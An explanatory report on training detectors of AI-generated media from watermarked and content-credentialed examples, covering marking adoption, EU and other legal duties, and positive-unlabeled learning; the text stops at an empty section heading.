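# Training synthetic-media detectors when only compliant generators supply labeled examples

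## How does a detector learn from marked media?

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that a generative model has produced or substantially altered. Synthetic-media detectors are programs that estimate whether a file is synthetic. Social networks use them to decide which posts to label, and forensic examiners use them on disputed evidence. Most detectors are classifiers. A builder gives the program many files already labeled as synthetic or genuine, and training adjusts the program until it reproduces those labels.

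Sorting the files is a large part of the work, and some makers of generators now do part of it as a side effect of marking what their models produce. A mark is any machine-readable sign of AI origin, and a compliant generator is one whose output normally carries a mark when it leaves the generator, by choice or by law. Anyone who can read these marks gets labeled examples without having to sort the files. Other generators add no mark, and marks also get lost as files travel. People most need a detector for synthetic media with no readable mark, or unmarked media, but nobody has sorted those files. Whether a detector trained on marked output also works on unmarked output depends first on how the labels are produced.

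### Signed metadata and invisible watermarks

One of the two main kinds of mark is signed metadata, which accompanies the content. Its leading standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), the generating tool writes a set of assertions, which are structured statements about the file, such as which software made it and when. One assertion must tie the record to the content, typically through a hash, a number computed from the file's data that changes if the data change. The tool then gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key. The record can be stored inside the file or in a separate file elsewhere.

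To read a Content Credential, software checks the signature, recomputes the hash and looks up a field named digitalSourceType. The value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that a model made the whole item, while "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that a model altered or enhanced an existing one. A credential alone is not evidence of AI origin, because camera manufacturers and news organisations use the same standard to vouch for real photographs.

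An invisible watermark is a pattern in the content itself. The most widely shared one is SynthID, from Google DeepMind. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe its image version in *SynthID-Image* as a pair of neural networks. An encoder f turns a finished image x into a nearly identical image f(x), and a decoder g outputs whether any given image contains the watermark. The team trains the two together so that g detects the watermark in f(x) but not in x, under a limit on perceptual distance, d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε, that keeps the change too small to see. They also apply random compression, cropping and similar changes during training so that the decoder can find the watermark in damaged copies. They then set a threshold on the decoder's score so that it flags at most a chosen share of unwatermarked images, such as one in a thousand. Because the encoder works on finished images, it fits any generator,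 and several companies can put the same watermark on the output of different models.

### Mark readers, forensic detectors and provenance classifiers

Public discussion tends to run three kinds of tool together under the name "AI detector".

A mark reader checks for a known mark and gives no information about media without one. Google's SynthID Detector, a website the company opened to the public in October 2026, is a mark reader. It finds the watermark in media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google warns visitors that "This is not a general AI detector" (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). OpenAI runs its own reader, Verify, for its Content Credentials and SynthID watermarks. OpenAI explains that a file with no signal may still have come from OpenAI, because the file is too old, came through an unsupported product, or had its metadata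 stripped or its watermark degraded.

A forensic detector classifies media as synthetic or genuine from the content alone. In their review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trace the cues that such detectors have used. Early detectors looked for the traces that image generators leave when they enlarge a small picture, which often appear as odd regularities in the image's frequencies. After diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step, became dominant, researchers turned to reconstruction. This method relies on the fact that an image a model could have made tends to change less than a camera photograph when passed through that model. Recent detectors add features from large models pretrained on ordinary pictures and captions. A detector's output estimates how closely a file resembles the kinds of synthesis in the detector's own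 training and calibration data. Jia and colleagues note that early detectors could often recognise one production pipeline more reliably than they could recognise synthetic media in general.

A provenance classifier only has to recognise the pipeline, because it estimates whether media came from one particular maker's models. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) treats this as a separate task from telling real from fake. A detector can get one right and the other wrong on the same picture. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran a commercial detector from Hive Moderation on 200 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. It flagged 168 as synthetic but named GPT-Image-2 as the most likely source of only 117 of those, attributing others to Gemini or Stable Diffusion.

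A builder whose marked examples all come from two or three companies may intend to make a forensic detector but end up with a provenance classifier for those companies. Testing it on the same companies' images would not reveal the mistake.

### From a mark to a training label

To train a detector on marks, a builder first collects files, such as images from social networks, and runs them through a mark reader. Restrictions on the readers make this difficult at scale. Rijo reports that Google's terms for the SynthID portal forbid bulk checking by software. Ali had no programming interface to OpenAI's reader, so he checked 400 images through an automated web browser, which took about four days because of rate limits. OpenAI has since begun to offer an interface, with higher limits for those who apply.

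Files in which a mark reader finds a mark become the synthetic class. Mark readers seldom flag a file by mistake. OpenAI's reader flagged none of Ali's 200 genuine photographs, though with so small a sample the true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.8%. However, a SynthID detection means that a model generated or edited the file, so a real photograph with an AI-filled corner gets the same label as a wholly invented scene. Content Credentials can separate the two cases if the metadata survive.

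The builder also needs genuine examples. Files in which the reader found no mark cannot supply them, because some of those files are synthetic. One option is to use pictures older than the generators, as Ali did with photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and early 2014. But these come from old cameras, and a classifier can learn to recognize the age of the camera instead of whether a picture is synthetic. Photographs with a camera maker's Content Credential would be more recent, though they show only what owners of such cameras shoot.

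Training then fits a function s(x) that gives each image a score between 0 and 1. A common method is to choose s to minimise

−(average of log s(x) over marked images) − (average of log(1 − s(x)) over genuine images),

a quantity that grows when marked images score low or genuine images score high. With unlimited data the best possible answer is

s(x) = m(x) / (m(x) + g(x)),

where m(x) is how common images like x are among the marked examples and g(x) is how common they are among the genuine ones. Unmarked synthetic images appear nowhere in this expression. The score they get depends on whether they happen to look more like the marked pile or the genuine pile. Moreover, the watermark is still in the marked images during training, and a classifier may learn to spot that pattern and little else.

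The last step is setting the threshold, the score above which the detector flags an image. Builders usually choose it using images they held out of training, to keep false alarms at a tolerable rate.

### How to count the errors

Ali used the usual measures to test a freely available forensic detector. Its builder had fine-tuned SigLIP2, an image model, on 60,000 AI-generated and 60,000 human-made images before GPT-Image-2 existed. Ali ran the detector on 2,000 GPT-Image-2 pictures and 2,000 of the Flickr photographs.

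| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,701 | 299 | 2,000 |
| Genuine | 336 | 1,664 | 2,000 |

Recall is the share of synthetic items that the detector flags, here 1,701 out of 2,000, or 85%. Papers on watermarks call recall the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items the detector wrongly flags, here 336 out of 2,000, or 16.8%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are synthetic, here 1,701 out of 2,037, or 83.5%.

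Precision, unlike recall and the false positive rate, depends on the mix of files. Write π for the class prior, the share of all items in a pool that are synthetic, R for recall and F for the false positive rate. Then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Ali's pool was half synthetic. If only one image in ten were synthetic, the same detector's precision would drop to 36%, and nearly two in three of the images it flagged would be real photographs. A precision figure is therefore of little use without the class prior, which nobody knows exactly for media in circulation.

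Researchers, especially in audio, often combine recall and false alarms into one number, the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. The detector in the table misses 15% of synthetic media and wrongly flags 16.8% of real media. Raising its threshold slightly would increase misses and reduce false alarms until the two rates met, so its EER on this test is between 15% and 16.8%. EER is useful for comparing detectors, but achieving it in practice requires finding the right threshold, which takes labeled examples of both classes.

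Another detector in the same study, Community Forensics, shows how much that assumption hides. It was trained on 2.7 million images and output from 4,803 generators. At its standard threshold, it wrongly flagged one genuine photograph and caught only 150 of the 2,000 synthetic images, a recall of 7.5%. Ali plotted the scores and found that the two groups did separate, but at a far lower threshold. Ali could see this because the origins of the GPT-Image-2 pictures were known. Without labeled output from a generator, someone would see only that the detector almost never flags an image, and could not tell whether its threshold was badly placed or it had learned nothing useful.

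### Where the labels run out

Synthetic media can lack a label because the generator never marked it, the mark was lost, or the trainer cannot read the mark.

Some makers of generators have little reason to mark their output. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, point out that providers may expect disclosure to put customers off, and cite reports that OpenAI held back a watermark for ChatGPT's text in 2024 partly because it feared losing users. Other makers rely on a visible logo, which software that reads machine-readable marks cannot use. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made 17 photorealistic images and videos with ten popular tools in September 2026. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signals, but Luma's tool supplied only a visible watermark.

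Marks can also disappear after generation, when people remove them on purpose or upload the files to social media. The same team uploaded their files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded the ones the platforms let them retrieve. Most of the original marks were gone, although OpenAI's and Google's tools for reading marks could still find their own.

In Ali's small sample of 200 GPT-Image-2 pictures from posts on X, some marks were lost and others were probably never added. None of the pictures still had Content Credentials, because X strips metadata on upload. Only 36 (18%) had a readable SynthID watermark, all of them among the 55 posted on or after 25 April 2026. OpenAI most likely switched the watermark on at about that date. The later pictures without a readable watermark may be older images posted late, or copies in which the watermark is too damaged to read.

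The last route depends on who trains the detector. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US standards agency, distinguishes public watermarks, which anyone can detect, from private ones, which only a privileged group can. Keys are kept secret because someone who holds one may be able to forge the watermark. Queries to watermark readers are limited because an attacker can use them to test whether an attempt at removal has worked. Both precautions deprive outside researchers of labels, so the same image may be a labeled example for Google and an unlabeled one for a university laboratory.

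All this leads to an awkward sum. Let c be the label frequency, the share of synthetic items that carry a readable mark, and let r be a forensic detector's recall on unmarked media. Someone who uses a mark reader and the detector together catches

c + (1 − c) × r

of all synthetic items. The detector's recall on marked media has dropped out, because the mark reader catches those items anyway. With c at 18%, as in Ali's sample, a detector with r at 85% brings the total to 88%, while one with r at 10% brings it to 26%, even if it recognises every marked image without fail. Yet recall on marked media is exactly what a builder can measure by holding back some of the labeled examples. The quantity that decides whether the detector was worth building is r, and it concerns files for which the builder has no labels.

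The value of c also varies, because a file's chance of getting a label depends on who made it. In the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, files from Gemini carried ordinary metadata, Content Credentials and SynthID. Files from Grok and Adobe had ordinary metadata and Content Credentials but no SynthID, and those from Kling had ordinary metadata and a visible logo. Coverage also varies within a company by product, file type and date, as OpenAI says its own does. A trainer who gathered images from social networks, where metadata seldom survives, and ran them through SynthID readers would therefore collect many images from Gemini and ChatGPT and almost none from Grok, Adobe, Kling or Luma.

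## Which generated media carries a mark, and which does not?

The label frequency c depends on what happens to each generator's output. For each generator, write w for its share of all the synthetic items in a pool, a for the share of its output that leaves with a mark, s for the share of those marks that last as far as the pool, and k for whether the trainer can read that kind of mark (1 if so, 0 if not). Then c is the sum over all generators:

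c = Σ w × a × s × k.

In a hypothetical pool of synthetic images, generator A makes 50% and marks them all, and 60% of its marks survive. Generator B makes 20% and marks them in a format the trainer cannot read. Generator C makes 30% and marks nothing. Then c is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, and every image with a readable mark comes from A. Among the images without a readable mark, only two in seven come from A, and the rest come from B and C, which supply no labels.

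Researchers have measured a and s for some real generators. The shares w are harder to measure because that requires knowing who made the unmarked files.

### Which generators add marks

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) is the widest survey of image generators and covers tests of 50 popular systems. The team searched Google for "AI image generation" to find ten companies that run their own model, and kept only tools that people in Europe could try for free. The same search gave another 30 systems, the top 15 from Google and the top 15 from Apple's App Store, which the team sorted by whether the operator named the outside model it used. The last ten came from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Five were the most downloaded image models that visitors could run on the page, and five were trending small apps.

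The team made at least two images with each system, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a prompt for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then inspected each file's metadata, ran the public checker for Content Credentials, and tried the two watermark readers they could obtain, Google's and an open-source one that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use. They also read each operator's documentation.

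| Group | Systems | Marked at least some images |
|---|---|---|
| Companies running their own model (e.g. ChatGPT, Gemini, Midjourney) | 10 | 8 |
| Apps and sites that name the outside model they use (e.g. Bing, Canva) | 15 | 6 |
| Open models hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Apps and sites that do not name their model | 15 | 3 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) |

The paper's abstract overstates the marking at these 19 systems by calling it adequate. Five of them marked only some of their images, and six relied on ordinary unsigned metadata, which anyone can delete. However, the team may have undercounted marks. It could have missed a company's private watermark, and some systems had no download button, so saving the image another way may have removed its metadata.

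The 38% is also a share of systems, while c depends on shares of images. In the table, ChatGPT counts the same as an app with a few thousand users. If the big services make most of the images in circulation, the share of images marked at generation could be well above 38%.

Marking can vary even within one website. Leonardo.Ai appeared twice in the sample because it offers both its own model and models from Black Forest Labs. The audit found no mark on images from Leonardo's own model, but it found a watermark on some images from the Black Forest Labs models. Whether a Leonardo.Ai image could become a labeled example therefore depended on which model the user chose.

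### What the law requires

All of this predates the main legal duty, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-made. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that a later amendment, the AI Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The second deadline has only just passed, so the 2026 measurements below come from a period when many older systems were still exempt.

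The marking duty applies to products offered in the EU wherever the provider is based. This matters because only three of the 40 companies and apps that the 2025 audit found outside Hugging Face had a provider based in an EU country. According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026), a summary of the European Commission's guidelines, the duty does not cover standard editing such as noise removal, very short outputs, source code, or live content such as video games where marking is not technically feasible.

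China's measures on identifying AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, require providers to write a label into a file's metadata and platforms to check for it. California's AI Transparency Act requires makers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure and offer a free tool to read it. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the act's start date to 2 August 2026.

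Generators mark their files differently depending on the rules that apply to them. In the 2026 test of ten tools, files from the Chinese video generators Kling and HappyHorse had a metadata field named "AIGC", while the checker for Content Credentials returned an error on them. A trainer who relied on that checker and on SynthID readers would count these files as unmarked. In the formula, for Kling, a is close to 1 and k is 0.

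### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The AI Act does not specify what kind of mark is good enough. The Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, gives more detail for companies that sign it. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues judge in the code that no single technique yet meets the Act's requirements for media that spreads online. Signatories therefore put both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark on images, audio and video. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs none.

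Signatories must also offer free mark readers. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who send very large numbers of files, but independent researchers, universities, journalists and regulators always get free access with no limit on volume. This guarantee may be the most useful part of the Code for anyone training a detector. Google, which bans bulk checking on its SynthID portal, has signed the Code. If signatories honour the guarantee, k will rise for outside laboratories. The companies are not allowed to train on the files people submit, since the Code requires them to delete each file right after checking it.

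As an optional third element, the Code lets signatories add a "forensic detection mechanism" that recognises their own system's output after someone has stripped the marking. The drafters judged such tools not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements, and they let companies restrict the results to verified experts. The mechanism is a provenance classifier, which a company can train easily because it can generate as many unmarked examples of its own output as it needs. It would identify files that had lost their marks, but would not help detect output from generators that never marked anything.

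For text, k can be 0 even at companies that mark everything. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark text from every Claude model released after 2 August, with no way for users to switch it off. When the paper was written, no public tool could check for either watermark, although Anthropic had promised one, so people outside the two companies could not use the marks to identify the text. The Code partly permits this, because signatories may limit access to their watermark readers for free-form text to verified experts.

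The European Commission (2026) keeps a public list of signatories. On 18 November 2026 it had 103 names for the section on marking, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs. Synthesia, which makes synthetic video presenters, and the voice company Resemble.ai had also signed. Many large generators were missing:

- images: Midjourney, Ideogram, Adobe and Stability AI;
- video: Runway, Luma, Kuaishou (which makes Kling) and ByteDance (which owns CapCut);
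- voice: ElevenLabs;
- images and video from Grok: xAI.

Companies that have not signed the Code may still mark their files. They have the same legal duty as signatories, and the European Commission says they must show national authorities that their own methods are adequate. In the September 2026 test, files from Grok, Adobe, CapCut and Runway all carried valid Content Credentials, and Runway's image also had a SynthID watermark. Outsiders may not find both layers of marking in a signatory's files. In the same test, the image from Meta's tool carried a plain metadata field and nothing else the testers could read, while a video from OpenAI's Sora 2 had Content Credentials but no detectable SynthID. The deadline for older systems had not yet arrived, and Meta had earlier said that it uses an invisible watermark but had not shared the tool for reading it. For someone training a detector, testing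 a generator's files is a better guide than checking whether its maker signed the Code.

### What happens to marks on social media

In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 marked images and videos to see what platforms do with them. After 24 hours the platforms had put a visible AI label on 36 of the 59 uploads. Instagram labeled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17, and YouTube, where they could upload only videos, 5 of 8.

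Fifteen of the 17 files had a readable mark, but platforms often failed to label those 15. X did not label the two Adobe files or the two CapCut files, though all four had valid Content Credentials, and TikTok did not label either of OpenAI's files. Luma's image and video had no machine-readable mark, yet Instagram labeled the image and YouTube labeled the video. Those platforms must use other evidence too. YouTube has disclosed that it runs an internal detection system, without describing it.

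The upload removed most metadata and Content Credentials, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own tools look for survived. In the formula, s was therefore close to zero for generators that rely on metadata, such as Grok and Adobe, and much higher for those that watermark the content itself.

When TikTok labels a post, it writes the label into the file's metadata and adds a Content Credential. YouTube did something similar on some files. TikTok's mark shows that the platform labeled the post, which is weaker evidence than a generator's signed record because the label can be based on what the person who posted the file declared.

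For posts by ordinary users, the best evidence is a sample of 500 that the same team drew from 10,722 posts collected in August. The team had found 400 of these with keywords on sensitive subjects, such as "war", "trump" and "migrants", and the other 100 with words such as "aigenerated". Three of the researchers annotated the posts by eye against the Commission's guidelines on deepfakes. Among the 400 posts from the sensitive keywords, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14, or 33%, carried a platform's AI label. With so few posts, the true share could plausibly lie between about 20% and 48%. The annotators also called a post synthetic only on clear visual evidence, so they will have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts in which they saw no clear sign of AI had a platform's AI label.

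The 33% is a labeling rate and shouldn't be read as an estimate of c, because platforms label some files that have no mark and fail to label many that do. In the upload test, where nearly every file arrived with its marks intact, platforms labeled 61% of uploads. If the deepfakes had arrived in the same state, we would expect a similar rate, or a higher one once creators' own disclosures are added. The lower rate suggests that many of these posts reached the platform without a mark, but the two samples differ in too many ways to estimate how many.

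### Why open-weight models and private fine-tunes escape

Some generators have no operator who could add a mark. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. Marks seldom come with the download, because software around the model adds most of them. A separate program writes and signs the metadata, and SynthID's image encoder marks the finished picture. A watermark can also be added during generation, for instance as a pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, but the user's software supplies that noise too. Whoever runs the model can leave out any of these steps, and a hobbyist who writes a simpler program may do so unintentionally.

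Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) describe AI watermarking in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* as a collaboration between the company that provides a generator and the people who check for its output. They list self-hosted models and providers who opt out as the obvious gap.

Stability AI and Black Forest Labs both publish watermarking code alongside some of their models, and the 2025 audit found the watermark on images from Stability AI's own website. It found no mark on images from two Stability AI models and one Black Forest Labs model that visitors could run on Hugging Face, because the pages running the models did not apply one. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest building a robust watermark into the model itself, so that images carry it unless someone removes it from the model. They note that researchers at Meta have worked on such methods.

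European law requires less marking from makers of models than from makers of finished products. An app built on an open model has to mark its output like any other app. But McCann FitzGerald reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, whose makers are only encouraged to add marks. Under the Code of Practice, most signatories must forbid users to remove metadata marks, but those who release open-source systems need only tell users in the documentation that leaving the marks in place is good practice.

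Private fine-tunes are even harder for regulators and detector builders to reach. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little more on new examples. A person can fine-tune an open-weight image model on a few dozen photographs of one politician, which creates a new generator that does not appear in any app store or audit. The Act's marking duty falls on providers, which McCann FitzGerald describes as organisations that make an AI system available to others under their own name. Someone who keeps a fine-tune on a home computer does not obviously fit that description, and a regulator would have no way of knowing about the model anyway. Open weights let detector builders generate as many examples as they want, but only from models that their makers have released.

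### How marked and unmarked media are likely to differ

The best-measured difference is between makers. In 2025, companies running their own models usually marked their images, while hosted open models and small apps usually did not. The law may since have changed what small apps do, but we can't tell from the September 2026 test, which covered ten well-known tools and no hosted open models or small apps. Marking also depends on an image's age, because images made before a company began marking still circulate, such as the GPT-Image-2 images on X from before late April 2026.

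The evidence on subject matter is more mixed, though there is a direct measurement for text. A text watermark works by nudging the model's choice among acceptable next words, and computer code offers few such choices. When Nemecek and colleagues ran the published version of SynthID's text watermark on two open-weight models, detection on code was near chance. So even when a company watermarks everything it generates, its code will seldom yield a label, though its essays often will.

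With images, the link between subject and mark is an inference, though a reasonable one. Several of the large companies in the 2025 audit refused requests for obvious deepfakes, such as the one of Trump, and these companies were also the most likely to add marks. Someone who wants a realistic fake of a politician may therefore have to use a generator that is less likely to add them. The 2026 annotators found many AI depictions of politicians, as well as fabricated war footage, but did not trace which tools made them.

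Intent is the hardest of the three to measure. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms labeled deepfakes much more often when the team had located the post through an AI-related keyword than through a sensitive one. People who write "aigenerated" in a caption may be more willing to disclose or less inclined to strip marks, but the keyword may also prompt the platform to look harder. The study could not separate these explanations. Some people who want to deceive presumably choose unmarked tools or remove marks, but nobody has counted them. Many others have different reasons, so an unmarked file is weak evidence of bad faith. After Anthropic's announcement, a tool that claimed to remove the text watermark gained more than ten thousand endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week. Nemecek and colleagues found no published evidence that it worked, and the users' most prominent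 complaint was that watermarking would spoil generated code.

All three differences apply mainly to media that never had a mark, and less to media that lost one. A Gemini picture that someone has photographed off a screen came from the same model as the marked Gemini pictures, and differs from them only in what has happened to it since. Marked media gives a detector plenty of training examples from that model, but possibly none that resemble the output of a private fine-tune. The detector's accuracy on unmarked media will therefore depend heavily on how much of that media lost a mark and how much never had one. No audit has measured this split, and measuring it would be difficult because a mark reader can't distinguish the two.

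## Can marked fakes and a pile of unlabeled media be enough to train on?

Files without a readable mark cannot simply be treated as genuine, but they are tempting training material. The genuine photographs among them come from the same recent phones and platforms as the files the detector will later have to classify, and a builder who has run a mark reader already has far more such files than marked ones.

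Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a classifier on labeled examples of one class, called the positives (here, marked fakes), and an unlabeled mixture of both classes. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give medical records as a typical source of such data. A record lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. Likewise, a file without a mark may still be fake.

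### What happens if unmarked counts as genuine

The simplest approach is to assume that every unmarked file is genuine and train the detector to tell marked files from unmarked ones. Bekker and Davis note that people often do this even though the assumption is plainly false.

If a pool of 10,000 files contains 2,000 synthetic ones, and 1,000 of those carry a readable mark, the class prior π is 0.2 and the label frequency c is 0.5. The 9,000 unmarked files include the other 1,000 synthetic ones. Suppose 100 files in the pool look much alike and are all synthetic. If about half of them carry marks, the classifier is trained to call about 50 of them "synthetic" and the rest "genuine". The best score it can give to files of this kind is about 0.5.

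In general, no file can score above c, however obviously fake it is. If c were 18%, as in Ali's sample of posts from X, the most obvious fakes would score about 0.18, and a detector with the usual threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing.

Large neural networks can do even worse, because they can memorise individual training files. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes how networks trained this way come to confidently classify unlabeled positives as negatives. In the example, the network would memorise 1,000 fakes as real photographs.

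### Rescaling the scores

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved that under one assumption the distortion is a constant factor, so a builder can undo it by division. The assumption is that labels are selected completely at random (SCAR). This means that every synthetic item is equally likely to carry a readable mark, whatever it looks like:

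P(marked | synthetic, x) = P(marked | synthetic) = c.

The proof takes three lines. Only synthetic files carry marks, so

P(marked | x) = P(marked and synthetic | x).

By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals

P(synthetic | x) × P(marked | synthetic, x).

SCAR turns the last factor into c, which gives

P(marked | x) = c × P(synthetic | x).

A classifier trained to separate marked from unmarked files estimates the left-hand side. Dividing its score by c gives the probability that the file is synthetic. In the example, a score of 0.4 becomes 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the threshold on the undivided score should be 0.25 instead of 0.5. Ranking files from most to least suspicious doesn't require c, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged.

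Here x must mean the content without the watermark, because a classifier that sorts files by their watermark gives no information about unmarked fakes.

The figure of 0.8 applies to a file whose marking nobody has checked. A forensic detector usually works behind a mark reader, on files the reader has already passed over, and for those the probability is lower. Of 100 files that score 0.4, about 80 are synthetic and 40 are marked. That leaves 60 unmarked files, of which 40 are synthetic, so an unmarked file with this score is synthetic with probability 0.67. Elkan and Noto's general formula is

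P(synthetic | x, unmarked) = ((1 − c) / c) × (score / (1 − score)).

They also use it for training, by including each unlabeled file twice, once as a positive with weight 0.67 (for a score of 0.4) and once as a negative with weight 0.33. They tested both methods on protein records, with 2,453 entries from a specialised database as the positives and 4,906 from a general database as the unlabeled set. Earlier hand-checking had shown that 348 of the unlabeled entries were positives. Both methods worked better than the best previous technique.

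The builder still needs to estimate c, the fraction of fakes that are marked. Elkan and Noto recommend holding some marked files out of training and averaging the classifier's scores on them. If no genuine file could be mistaken for a marked one, each of those files should score exactly c. In a small simulation, they labeled 20% of the positives and got an estimate of 0.193 from 20 held-out labeled points.

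When genuine and synthetic files overlap, however, the average comes out too low. Suppose half of the held-out marked files are of a kind that only generators produce, and score 0.5, while the other half are of a kind that is 80% synthetic, and score 0.4. The average is 0.45, below the correct value of 0.5. The builder would conclude that the pool contains about 2,220 fakes instead of 2,000, and would convert a score of 0.4 into an 89% probability of being synthetic, when the true probability is 80%. Generator makers try to create this overlap, so the bias should grow as generators improve.

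### Subtracting the fakes from the pool

Division only works if the scores are accurate probabilities, and a network that has memorised its training files does not produce them. The alternative is to change the quantity that training minimises. Marthinus du Plessis and colleagues showed how to do this in 2014 and 2015. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) sets out the argument and its weak point.

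A loss is a number that grows as a score moves away from the right answer. For any group of files, write S(group) for the average loss if the right answer is "synthetic" and G(group) for the average loss if it is "genuine". The error that matters, called the risk, is

π × S(synthetic) + (1 − π) × G(genuine).

Nobody has a clean set of genuine files, so the second term looks impossible to compute. But the pool is a mixture of the two classes, which means that

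G(pool) = π × G(synthetic) + (1 − π) × G(genuine).

Rearranging gives the missing term as G(pool) − π × G(synthetic). Under SCAR the marked files are a random sample of all synthetic files, so they can stand in for the whole class:

risk = π × S(marked) + [G(pool) − π × G(marked)].

The bracketed term is the total loss from alarms in the unlabeled pool, minus the part that must come from fakes. The remainder is the loss from false alarms.

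Suppose each mistake counts as a loss of 1, and a detector flags 900 of the 1,000 marked files and 2,200 of the 10,000 files in the pool. The first term is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the bracket is 0.22 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.04. The risk is 0.06, or 600 mistakes in 10,000 files, made up of 200 missed fakes and 400 false alarms. The builder gets this estimate without knowing that any particular file is genuine.

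An unlabeled pool can even be worth more than a modest set of verified photographs. Kiryo and colleagues report a theoretical result that PU learning is likely to beat ordinary training when

π / √(marked files) + 1 / √(pool size) < (1 − π) / √(genuine files).

With 1,000 marked files and 10,000 unlabeled ones, the break-even point is about 2,400 verified genuine files. It rises to about 12,000 with a million unlabeled files. This result assumes SCAR, a known π and a model that is not too flexible, but modern image networks are too flexible to meet the last condition.

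### When the estimate goes below zero

The true risk from false alarms can't be negative, but the estimate of it in the bracket can. Suppose a network memorises the marked files, flags all 1,000 of them, and flags nothing else. It misses every unmarked fake, yet S(marked) is 0, G(marked) is 1 and G(pool) is 0.1, so the formula gives 0 + 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, or minus 1,000 mistakes. The subtraction is valid only if the network treats marked and unmarked fakes alike, and a network that memorises the marked files doesn't. Because training minimises the estimated risk, it pushes a flexible network towards this useless solution. If the loss has no upper limit, the estimate can keep falling indefinitely.

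Kiryo and colleagues trained a network to tell even digits from odd ones on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled ones. The estimated risk on the training data kept falling and went negative. On test data, the network at first did better than one trained on 100 even and 50 odd labeled digits, but later did worse.

Their correction puts a floor under the bracket:

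risk = π × S(marked) + max{0, G(pool) − π × G(marked)}.

Training processes the data in small batches. When the bracket goes below zero on a batch, the algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction, which undoes some of the memorising. In the example, a network that flags every marked file would have to flag about 2,000 files in the pool before the bracket got back to zero. It already flags 1,000, and the ones it adds will tend to be those most like the marked files.

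The corrected, non-negative method ended with the lowest test error on the digits. Kiryo and colleagues then trained deep networks on four standard datasets with 1,000 labeled positives each. On three, the non-negative method beat ordinary training on the same positives plus a few hundred labeled negatives, and on the fourth the two were about equal.

Even with the floor, very flexible networks can overfit when labeled positives are scarce, as Hou, Chaib-draa and colleagues (2017) point out in *Generative Adversarial Positive-Unlabelled Learning*. A laboratory that can read few marks is in this situation. Researchers are still adjusting the formula. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026), for example, develops a version for pools in which one class is much rarer than the other, as synthetic media may be in many real collections.

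A builder working with marks can also fall into a trap that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found in much of the research literature. The formula requires a pool that mirrors the whole population. A mark reader, however, takes the marked files out, and what remains contains fewer fakes. Its class prior is

(1 − c)π / (1 − cπ),

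which in the example is 1,000 out of 9,000, or 11%, not 20%. The detector described earlier would flag 1,300 of those 9,000 files, or 14.4%. With π left at 0.2, the bracket comes to 0.144 − 0.18, which is negative even though the detector has not memorised anything and raises 400 false alarms.

The remedy is to put the marked files back into the pool when computing G(pool). In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, this raised the accuracy of du Plessis's method from 80.2% to 85.9% and that of the non-negative method from 82.0% to 85.5%. Without the correction, accuracy fell as the number of labeled positives rose, so collecting more marked files would have made a detector worse.

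### Where the class prior comes from

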